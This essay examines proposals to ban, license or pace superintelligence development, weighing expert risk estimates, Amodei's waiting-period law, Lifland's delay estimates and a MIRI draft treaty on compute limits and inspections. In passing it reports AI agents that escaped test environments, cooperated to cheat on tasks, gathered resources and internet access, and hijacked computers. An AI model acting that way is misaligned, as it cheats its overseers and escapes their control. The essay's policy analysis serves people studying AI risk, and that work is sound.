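A regulator would also find that tests of similar skills give conflicting results. In August 2026, "TASTE", by Baig, Joren and Benton, reported that the best model agreed with expert judgements 60% of the time when choosing the better of two safety research proposals, against an estimated 77% for humans. In October, "TasteVal", by Jaffe and Sherburn, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 human experts. Both tests measure judgement about research, so someone would have to decide which one counts.

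Results also depend on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored much higher on the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3. The word "can" in the definition presumably refers to the better result, but then a regulator could never rule out that someone would later find a better setup.

Tegmark helped produce a scoring system with Yoshua Bengio, Dan Hendrycks and others that divides intelligence into ten domains and compares a model with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A regulator could use something like this, but a model with full marks would only have matched an educated adult, which is well short of superintelligence.

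The greatest difficulty is that the signers want to prohibit *development*, so a regulator has to decide whether to allow a system before it exists. Zvi reads the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. That is sensible as a principle, but it makes the legality of a training run depend on a forecast of that chance, and Ball and Tegmark would give very different forecasts.

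None of this shows that a law is impossible. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger TsviBT asked whether fuzzy definitions would make a ban unworkable, since the legal system uses them all the time. Hernández answers that courts can tolerate occasionally confusing murder with manslaughter because civilisation survives the mistake. She compares a vague ban to tax law, under which large companies legally do perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent.

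### Three ways to read the ban

The statement could be read as calling for a legal limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But it doesn't give a number, and the effect of a limit would depend on where it was set. European law already imposes extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A ban at that level would stop practically all frontier training today, while a limit just above the largest run so far would only block the next increase in scale. Neither would affect existing models, including those now used to help design their successors.

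A fixed limit also weakens with time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year (again an invented rate), an ability that takes eight times the legal limit today would fit within it in three years. Hernández would prefer limits on dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself without help. She wants them to be as exact as the thresholds in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. But inspectors can weigh plutonium before anyone makes a bomb, while they can test a model's abilities only after it has been partly trained.

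Tegmark favours a second reading, in which a licence is granted on evidence of safety. He says such a law would be easy to write and would not have to define superintelligence. A company would have to convince independent experts that its system would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. He compares this with nuclear power, where he says a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. He also cites thalidomide, wrongly saying that it harmed over 100,000 American babies. The American regulator refused to approve the drug, and most of its roughly 10,000 victims were born in other countries. These facts support licensing better than his claim does.

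Ball replied that aviation regulators check that each part of a plane meets a known standard, rather than asking for proof that the plane will never crash, and that no such standards exist for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected the licensing board to take up other concerns. He would not worry much about the results if the Supreme Court voted only on whether a model was likely to take over the world. But a board with union representatives and other interested parties might block a beneficial model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen.

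The effect of a licence today would depend on what the board required developers to show. Tegmark would be happy to start with a single "very light" requirement, a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the American government. That would probably stop no current product if the board accepted rough estimates. In 2026, several companies would have failed a requirement to show that they could keep a model inside its test environment. But their models got out during testing, so a licence that applied only at launch would have come too late. The board would also have to approve some of the testing, which would make it much more powerful than Tegmark's comparison with restaurant inspections suggests.

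The third reading is a norm without enforcement, under which respectable companies would come to avoid building superintelligence. It would not stop any company today, and Marketing AI Institute noted in 2025 that laboratories at OpenAI and Meta were openly calling themselves "superintelligence labs". Over several years, a norm might make it harder for such laboratories to recruit staff or raise money. This reading is closest to what Alexander and Kokotajlo defended, and Ball's argument doesn't apply to it because a norm needs no institution to enforce it.

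Ball's argument is strongest against a worldwide compute limit with an exemption for official research. The institute encouraged the milder readings. Hardin's press release presents the demand as a call for controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development", and a strict compute limit would slow it down.

### Consensus as a legal condition

The first condition would keep the ban in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably". If a government enacted the ban with this condition, a court would have to know whose opinion counts toward that consensus.

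If consensus meant unanimity, a few dissenters could block development forever. If 1,000 scientists each had a 1% chance of dissenting however good the evidence was, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Typically about ten would dissent, so a law requiring 90% agreement would easily be satisfied. "Broad" suggests a threshold like this one, but the law would have to state the percentage.

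The choice of voters matters even more. Suppose that 850 of 1,000 general AI researchers are satisfied with a safety method, but only 40 of 100 alignment specialists, who presumably understand it best, are. The share satisfied is 81% if both groups vote and 40% if only the specialists do. Specialists may have entered the field because they were worried, and many general researchers work for companies that would profit from approval. Tegmark reasonably wants experts with no money at stake, but this would exclude many of the people who know the systems firsthand.

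Scientists can judge whether a method works, but "will be done safely" also requires them to predict whether a particular company or government will use it properly. A chemist may be sure that a process is safe if carried out carefully, but not know who will be using it.

Pollsters can at least measure the second condition, strong public support. A reader of Zvi's asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably none did before it was built. People came to trust other technologies by using them, which the ban is meant to prevent. A workable law would therefore have to replace consensus with a named panel, published criteria and a voting rule. A handful of people could then no longer hold a permanent veto, but whoever appointed the panel would have much of the power that worries Ball.

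### What pacing would require

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* avoid much of this trouble because they ask the US government to help develop the missing tools. Their letter doesn't name those tools, as Tim Fist, one of the commentators Zvi quotes, pointed out. Several seem unavoidable:

- Governments would have to know how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, wants companies to disclose more about their training runs and about how they use models internally. Monitoring public releases, which the letter mentions as work already under way, would miss most of this.
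- Each side would need a way to check the other's honesty. Zvi mentions research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute showing that, with enough information about the original run, someone can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. An inspector could then repeat a sample of a company's computations and see whether they match what the company reported.
- Companies might need legal permission to slow down together. Geoff Penington, another signer at OpenAI, expects problems with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
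- Somebody would have to decide when to slow down, by how much, and when to stop slowing down.

The right tools also depend on the danger, which the letter does not specify. Nate Soares complained that a reader will take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while some signers mean machines that copy themselves and replace humanity. Better security might deal with the first danger, but the second could require the power to stop all automated AI research at short notice.

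Even people who make specific proposals disagree about chips. Fist recommends stricter enforcement of the controls that keep advanced chips out of China. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes nearly the reverse, that America let China buy chips on equal terms in return for a Chinese ban on recursive self-improvement. The American government could adopt either policy and say it was doing what the signers had asked.

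## The argument that the statements ask for too little

Whether America sold China more chips or fewer, frontier development would continue, and pessimists think this is the real mistake. The best known of them are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky answered the pause letter in a Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), and in September 2025 he and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Applied to the consensus statements, their case has four steps:

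1. A superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone.
2. Alignment research will not be ready before somebody builds one.
3. A statement that lets frontier development continue therefore fails at its own aim of preventing a catastrophe.
4. Experts who ask for less than they think necessary mislead governments about the danger.

Critics who think the statements ask for too little conclude that experts should ask for a halt. Someone can accept the first two steps of their argument and still sign a weak statement in the hope that a stronger one will follow, as Soares himself has done.

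### The chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone

The book's central claim is about any group, anywhere, that builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. The claim gives no date, so a person who expects superintelligence only in 2100 could agree with it. MIRI puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments soon respond aggressively.

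Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be wrong, and that a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethal. LeCun and Pinker dispute most of this. In support of the second claim, MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. On this view, a company can't build an AI that can run a five-year research project without building one that pursues goals.

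For four such claims to give 90% together, each must be about 97% likely if the earlier ones are true (0.974⁴ ≈ 0.90). If each is 85% likely, the result is about 52%, which barely justifies the word "probably" and falls well short of MIRI's number. This kind of arithmetic can be unfair, since almost any prediction looks unlikely when split into enough parts. But a 90% estimate still requires high confidence in every part, including the part about goals, where researchers know least.

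Few people outside MIRI, even very worried ones, give estimates this high. Bensinger and colleagues themselves quote Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years and, in April 2024, as thinking the risk was above 50%. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two more estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris sees perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will end normal life for most people, by killing them or through side effects such as war. According to Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, estimated a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction or worse. These figures can't be meaningfully averaged because they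 cover different periods and disasters.

Soares thinks the gap between such estimates and his own hardly matters for policy. He says that if some engineers put a bridge's chance of collapse at 2–20% and others put it above 90%, the bridge would be closed immediately. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a 10% risk is acceptable. But one authority can close a bridge, and drivers can take another road, whereas closing one AI company leaves its rivals operating.

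Yudkowsky is this confident mainly because people usually learn to make a technology safe by surviving their mistakes. He argues that if the first attempt to control a superintelligence fails, nobody will be alive to make a second. This is true of a system strong enough to defeat everyone, but not of the weaker systems that come before it. His argument therefore depends on whether lessons from weak systems still hold for strong ones.

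The events of 2026 give some support to each side. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, and sacrificed themselves for the group. This is closer to what instrumental convergence predicts than Anthropic's four cases were, because the agents were gathering means that would be useful for almost any goal. On the other hand, nobody died, and developers now have a failure to study. But learning from mistakes works badly when they are noticed late, and developers were slow to notice this one. By this account, the agents began breaking loose in May, and OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and then not fully.

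### MacAskill's reply

The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, was disappointed by the book, although he considers the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". He calls the risk high but not extremely high, for example 1–40%, and his own estimate is 1–10%. He thinks the right response at those odds is "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow down a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

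He also thinks the book's message could do harm:

- People might neglect easier measures because they have set their hearts on a worldwide ban.
- They might accept bad trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development so heavily that a small group of humans could seize power.
- They might give up, since a ban lasting decades seems impossible to them.

MacAskill says he once tried to persuade a potential donor who was rich enough to double the world's charitable spending on AI safety. The donor took takeover risk very seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, and was annoyed at hearing such a "dumb idea". MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's Time article was a large part of the reason. One case is weak evidence, especially when its cause is a guess, but it shows how a demand can discredit unrelated proposals.

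Pessimists answered that MacAskill's easier wins would leave the risk too high. One reader of his reply doubted that they would bring it below 50%, let alone to a comfortable 0.1%. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure that alignment work will be insufficient. The same reader wanted to reverse the burden of proof and ask how MacAskill can be sure that it will be enough.

MacAskill doesn't need to be sure of that, because he isn't relying on alignment work alone. But he has no answer to a more modest objection from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who thinks it hard to be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence would end well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book argues for something much stronger than 10%. That is true, but 10% is within his own range, and he would presumably consider that risk too high to board an aircraft.

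After talking with Shlegeris, Bensinger accepted that he had misread MacAskill as roughly content with the present course. Bensinger said that if MacAskill favours government monitoring of computing power and having the option of a slowdown, this agreement matters far more to MIRI than whether the risk is 20–50% or worse. Shlegeris still thought that the book had made its strongest claim central without justifying it.

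MacAskill's best point still holds. Some pessimists say that only a worldwide halt would meaningfully reduce the risk, but that is true only if alignment research is nearly useless, even with extra time and help from advanced AI. The possibility that the research might fail isn't enough to support their claim.

### Whether alignment research can be ready

In his Time article, Yudkowsky wrote that it took more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023. He thought that making a superhuman intelligence safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take half as long, so he considered a six-month pause far too short. His estimate is a guess by analogy, and the history of AI doesn't show how hard alignment is.

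Yudkowsky has long been pessimistic about alignment. In a post on 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with this episode. According to a discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and Soares both think that humanity should not attempt alignment with its present intelligence. They would first make people more intelligent, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to those successors. Many people who doubt today's methods would disagree, since human researchers might still find better ones.

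The time available looks much shorter than 30 years. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence if nobody slows development. AI systems could help with alignment research, but they also help make AI more capable. Suppose alignment needs 30 more years of work at today's rate and superintelligence needs 10 (both figures are invented). If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment takes three years and superintelligence takes one, so a dangerous superintelligence still arrives first. To change the order, somebody has to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, or slow capabilities research down.

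It would also be hard to tell when alignment research was ready. According to Zvi, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier* under the name Xerxes said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. A partial test is whether the methods that align one generation of models keep working, without repairs, on the next, much more capable generation. The pessimists' second step becomes less plausible if they do, and more plausible if developers have to patch each generation after it has misbehaved.

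### Research compared with a halt

Pessimists argue that because alignment research will not be enough, a statement that relies on it fails. This does not follow, because a measure can be insufficient and still be the best one available.

Suppose safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe by half. A halt would cut it by 80%, but campaigners have only a 30% chance of getting one. In expectation, campaigning for a halt cuts the risk by 0.3 × 80% = 24%, so research does better. If research would instead cut the risk by only 5%, campaigning would be much better. If the two efforts don't affect each other, doing both in the first case would leave 0.5 × 0.76 = 38% of the original risk.

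| Effort | Cut in risk if research is effective | Cut in risk if research is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | 50% | 5% |
| Campaign for a halt only | 24% | 24% |
| Both | 62% | 28% |

The table does not include the original level of risk. If it is 90%, effective research lowers it to 45% and the campaign for a halt lowers it to about 68%. If it is 10%, research lowers it to 5% and the campaign lowers it to 7.6%. Effective research reduces the risk more in both cases. MacAskill and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about the level of risk and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how much research can achieve. In practice the two beliefs are connected, since Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk is so high partly because he expects research to fail.

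The level of risk determines how much harm is worth accepting to reduce it. Imagine a ten-year halt that delays new medicines which would have saved 20 million lives a year, or 200 million in all. If the risk is 90%, a halt that removes 80% of it saves 72% of eight billion people in expectation, or almost six billion. If the risk is 10%, it saves 640 million, still well above the 200 million lost. If the risk is 3%, it saves 192 million, and the halt is slightly worse than carrying on. These sums include only people alive now and leave out every other harm, such as the danger of tyranny that worries Dean Ball, so the real threshold could be much higher or lower. But a person could put the risk well below MIRI's 90% and still think such a halt is worthwhile.

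The two efforts probably do affect each other. A halt would give researchers more time and so make their work more valuable. Campaigning for a halt might drive away donors, as MacAskill fears, or make companies less willing to cooperate with outside researchers. Jurkovic thinks that in many of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe will require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6–12 months. He recommends lobbying AI companies and the government of California for this. He also wants some people to keep working on alignment and control, in case superintelligence arrives anyway.

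### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Dario Amodei has made the most detailed case for continuing more slowly. He gave two reasons for his change of mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones involved, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6–12 months such a group might take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

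He proposed three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training". At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined an American law with five elements:

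- Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
- For perhaps 60–90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen this wait.
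- The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model whose risk to the public was unacceptable.

Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm, both of which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) approves of in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also postponed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

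The wait restricts only research that makes AI more capable, so a company could use its best model for alignment work in the meantime. In the earlier example, this would help alignment catch up.

Amodei nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed this.

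The first reason is a strong objection to a pause in America while China continues, but a much weaker one to a pause that both governments accept and can verify. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that even a purely American slowdown would slow China somewhat, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

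His second reason describes a real harm, which Amodei feels personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a delay postpones most benefits, while extinction would cancel them, so the harm from delay has to be weighed against the size of the risk, as in the example of the medicines.

The third reason is the one that pessimists deny. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it, and that he treats good management and some caution as enough to make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he calls the best practices that Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy "woefully inadequate" for the systems that come next.

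One of Amodei's older objections to a pause no longer applies. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could teach researchers almost nothing about the dangers of capable agents, much as experiments on bacteria would teach them almost nothing about human psychology. He says current models are an almost endless source of insight, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. These are also good reasons for a long pause now.

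### How much time the plan would buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports the first three parts of Amodei's proposed law and agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models. He calls the second essay a step in the right direction, but he has used his group's model of AI progress to estimate how far Amodei's measures would delay two milestones. The first is the full automation of AI research and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these medians:

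| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait required by law | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The postponed training run has even less effect. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which an AI model learns from enormous amounts of data, by six weeks, but its other research continued. In Lifland's model, the postponement therefore delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

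The figures have wide margins of error, and they come from a group that expects AI to improve itself very quickly. The estimate for the legal wait is also generous, since it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, the longest delay in the table is five months, and Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. On these estimates, his waiting period falls short of that target unless the agency makes it much longer or blocks some models outright.

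Lifland thinks even two years would be too little, so he doubts that a domestic plan can make the risk "very small", as Amodei seems to hope. He wants an early pause partly to show China that America is serious about a treaty. If China refused a treaty, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models until their safeguards improve, because officials can measure computing power but would have to argue about whether a safeguard was good enough.

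This makes Lifland much more flexible than Yudkowsky. Lifland treats a halt as a starting point for negotiation and has a plan in case it fails.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is less patient. After the September essay, he compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50 when the only sane thing is to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have written 85 instead of 50. He optimistically assumes that it will take six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the delay would be shorter because research would continue with the older models.

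Slowing down helps the driver only if he can see far enough ahead to brake in time. At 50 km/h a car needs about a third of the braking distance it needs at 90, which could save him if the edge comes into view 30 metres ahead. In Häggström's version he can hardly see his own hand, so slowing down would not help. Amodei hopes that evaluators and alignment research will let the driver see further, while Häggström expects to drive over the edge before they do. At 85 km/h the car still needs almost nine-tenths of the original distance, so Häggström is right that a 14-day wait alone makes little difference either way.

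### Whether a mild request misleads governments

Yudkowsky wrote in Time that people who first hear about the danger and sensibly suggest not building such machines deserve to know how bad things are. They should not "be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it." Soares has made the same complaint about *Pacing the Frontier*. He thinks the phrase "To realize AI's potential" presents AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care, when it should be treated like a dangerous explosive. He also objects to the signers' mention of security measures, because readers will conclude that ordinary precautions can contain a self-improving superintelligence. He says engineers in any mature field with lives at stake would consider such a statement laughably negligent.

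Zvi finds some of this too harsh. He argues that security measures are necessary even if they are not enough, and that it is easier to get people to take a necessary step first and discuss what else is needed later. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also reacted more warmly than Soares, and after the letter came out he raised his estimate of the chance that the world would handle AI sensibly.

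A mild request misleads a government only if the people making it think much more is needed, and not all the signers do. Dean Ball says most of those he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. A senator who reads the letter as a call for moderate caution understands Ball but misunderstands Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed because he thinks "we must coordinate to slow down" to survive. Gao stated this view publicly, and Drake Thomas gave his 40% figure publicly too, so neither can be accused of hiding his views, but a busy senator will read the letter and not the comments.

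The tone of a warning can also mislead. Wennerberg complains that Hubinger mentions that everyone might die as if it were a fun fact, and that Shlegeris obscures the possibility with dry qualifications. The protest group Stop AI is at least clear when it writes on its posters that AI will kill us all.

Speaking plainly also has drawbacks, as the reaction to Yudkowsky's article shows. A reporter did raise the article at a White House press briefing, which more careful wording might not have achieved. When a sympathetic reader sent it to four friends, one concluded that the world should drastically slow AI development, while another supported safeguards but found the article overwrought. Other sympathetic readers expected it to alienate potential allies.

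The case for signing imperfect texts is that they make stronger requests easier later. *Today might be my last birthday*, a personal essay by a pessimist who used to think governments hopeless, lists the 2023 extinction statement among the things that now help to get governments' attention. A reader of Zvi's who sometimes talks to policymakers says letters like *Pacing the Frontier* give policymakers cover to act, because policymakers know they can't judge the subject themselves. Another reader expects the letter to fail, since physicists who signed letters against nuclear weapons had little influence, even though they had built the bomb. These are anecdotes. Comparing what legislators proposed before and after each statement would be better evidence, but it would be hard to separate a letter's effect from that of the break-ins at about the same time.

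Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept the argument at least sometimes. Both signed the extinction statement, according to their publisher's description of the book, which the bookseller Schweitzer Online reproduces. That statement called for less than the pause letter, which Yudkowsky refused to sign, but it didn't suggest that any particular measure would be enough. Signing the statement is consistent with his objection to the six-month pause, because he thinks a statement misleads people if it proposes an inadequate remedy, but not if it identifies the danger and leaves the remedy open.

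*Pacing the Frontier* falls in between, because tools for slowing AI development could also be used to stop it. Its drafters could answer much of the objection by letting each signer add an estimate of the risk and a preferred policy beside their name. The senator could then compare Ball's answers with Gao's.

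## The halts that pessimists propose instead

Most pessimists would name a halt as their preferred policy but would disagree about who must stop, for how long and on what condition. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one company stops, then resumes if nobody follows.

| Proposal | Who stops | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Every laboratory training systems above GPT-4 | At least six months | Mainly the passing of time |
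| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Everyone, including armed forces | Indefinitely | No stated condition |
| Scher and colleagues | All countries, led by the United States and China | Possibly decades | Good evidence that alignment works, and controls on misuse |
| Lifland | The United States first | While it negotiates with China | A treaty, or China's refusal of one |
| Irving | One company | Until it sees whether rivals follow | Rivals carrying on |
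| Alexander's second choice | The more careful companies together | As long as their lead lasts | Less careful rivals catching up |

People often criticize one kind of halt in this table with an objection that applies to another. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue about this. A supporter keeps describing a pause that America and China would both observe, and an opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead while America paused.

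### Yudkowsky's moratorium

Yudkowsky made the bluntest proposal in his 2023 Time article. He wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters where companies train AI, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms improved. No government or army would be exempt. He said he might allow one exception, for systems trained only on problems in biology and not on internet text, but would drop it if it complicated matters.

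Governments would also track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others would have to be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Many readers were shocked by that last part, but states already enforce some bans this way, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The article's more practical weakness is that Yudkowsky didn't explain who would decide that a country had broken the rules, or how anyone would know. Four of his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since tried to answer those questions.

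### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a complete treaty of 15 articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. A technical body under the council would run inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

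The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build one. This avoids most of the trouble over definitions that the *Statement on Superintelligence* runs into. The limits themselves are numbers of arithmetic operations:

| Training | Rule |
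|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developer hands over code and data beforehand, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

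A second set of rules covers chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register such clusters. The owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing chatbots. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would prevent training but still allow finished models to run, because training with 2025 methods needs much more traffic between chips.

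New chips would be fairly easy to track from the factory, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

### The arithmetic of the compute limit

The two sets of rules fit together. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format, and a developer might use 40% of that in practice. Sixteen chips then do

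16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second,

and reach the banned level after 10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate two years, because they assume an 8-bit format, in which the chip is twice as fast, and 50% use. On their assumptions the same chips reach the lower threshold of 10²² in 7.3 days. So a hobbyist with a legal cluster could easily cross the threshold for monitoring, but would need unusual patience to break the ban.

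A government could hide more than 16 chips. At the draft's rate of about 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip per second, about 390 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in a month. According to the draft's commentary, inspectors could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, might or might not find clusters of 1,000, and would have great difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100. A determined state could therefore probably break the limit in secret.

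That sounds worse than it is, because the limit is far below the size of the runs that worry people. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. Leading companies seldom publish such figures now, but Epoch found that the largest runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. After three years of that growth, a run would take 1.3–2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, more than a thousand times the limit. A secret project would need about 32,000 chips to do even 10²⁷ operations in a year, and inspectors would probably find them.

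Better algorithms gradually remove this margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, the 32,000 chips would shrink to about 1,200 after three years, close to the cluster size that inspectors might miss. After six or seven years, a company could legally train a model as capable as today's best within the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Lowering the limits to match would soon become unworkable, because a cluster limit of 16 chips, divided by three each year, would fall below one chip within three years.

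Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, which is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

A halt might slow the trend even without further rules, because it would stop the large experiments through which researchers find many improvements. But AI systems now do part of the research. According to the commentary on the November 2025 draft, models of that August didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. OpenAI's agents can now complete nearly half of the company's short research tasks. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them, which would be more invasive. A 2026 version of the draft would probably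 need such controls.

### Limits on research

To stop algorithms from improving, the draft restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Officials would classify this research as either controlled or prohibited, and would monitor the controlled work. Work on medicine, materials science, climate models and robots for particular tasks would remain allowed as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

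The nearest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled.

Enforcement would depend more on monitoring people than on monitoring machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might well stop a large secret laboratory, but it would be much less effective against three people with ordinary computers and a new idea, as the commentary concedes. The draft would therefore work best if AI continues to need enormous computing power, and a new method that needs far less could defeat it.

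Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea". One problem is that a mathematician who finds a faster way to solve equations for weather forecasting may also have found a faster way to train AI. Their draft provides secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, but she might still have to keep the result to herself.

### Inspections, force and China

A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection. The accused country has to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, and China and the United States both sit on it, so each could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Copying that rule wouldn't help in a council of two, but it might once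 the council had grown.

The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both countries use their own spies and satellites, and by requiring members to offer asylum to whistleblowers. An engineer at a secret data centre may be as afraid of superintelligence as anyone, and so may be willing to report it.

Penalties would start with extra monitoring, confiscation of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. That member would have to announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries that never joined would face the same measures. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

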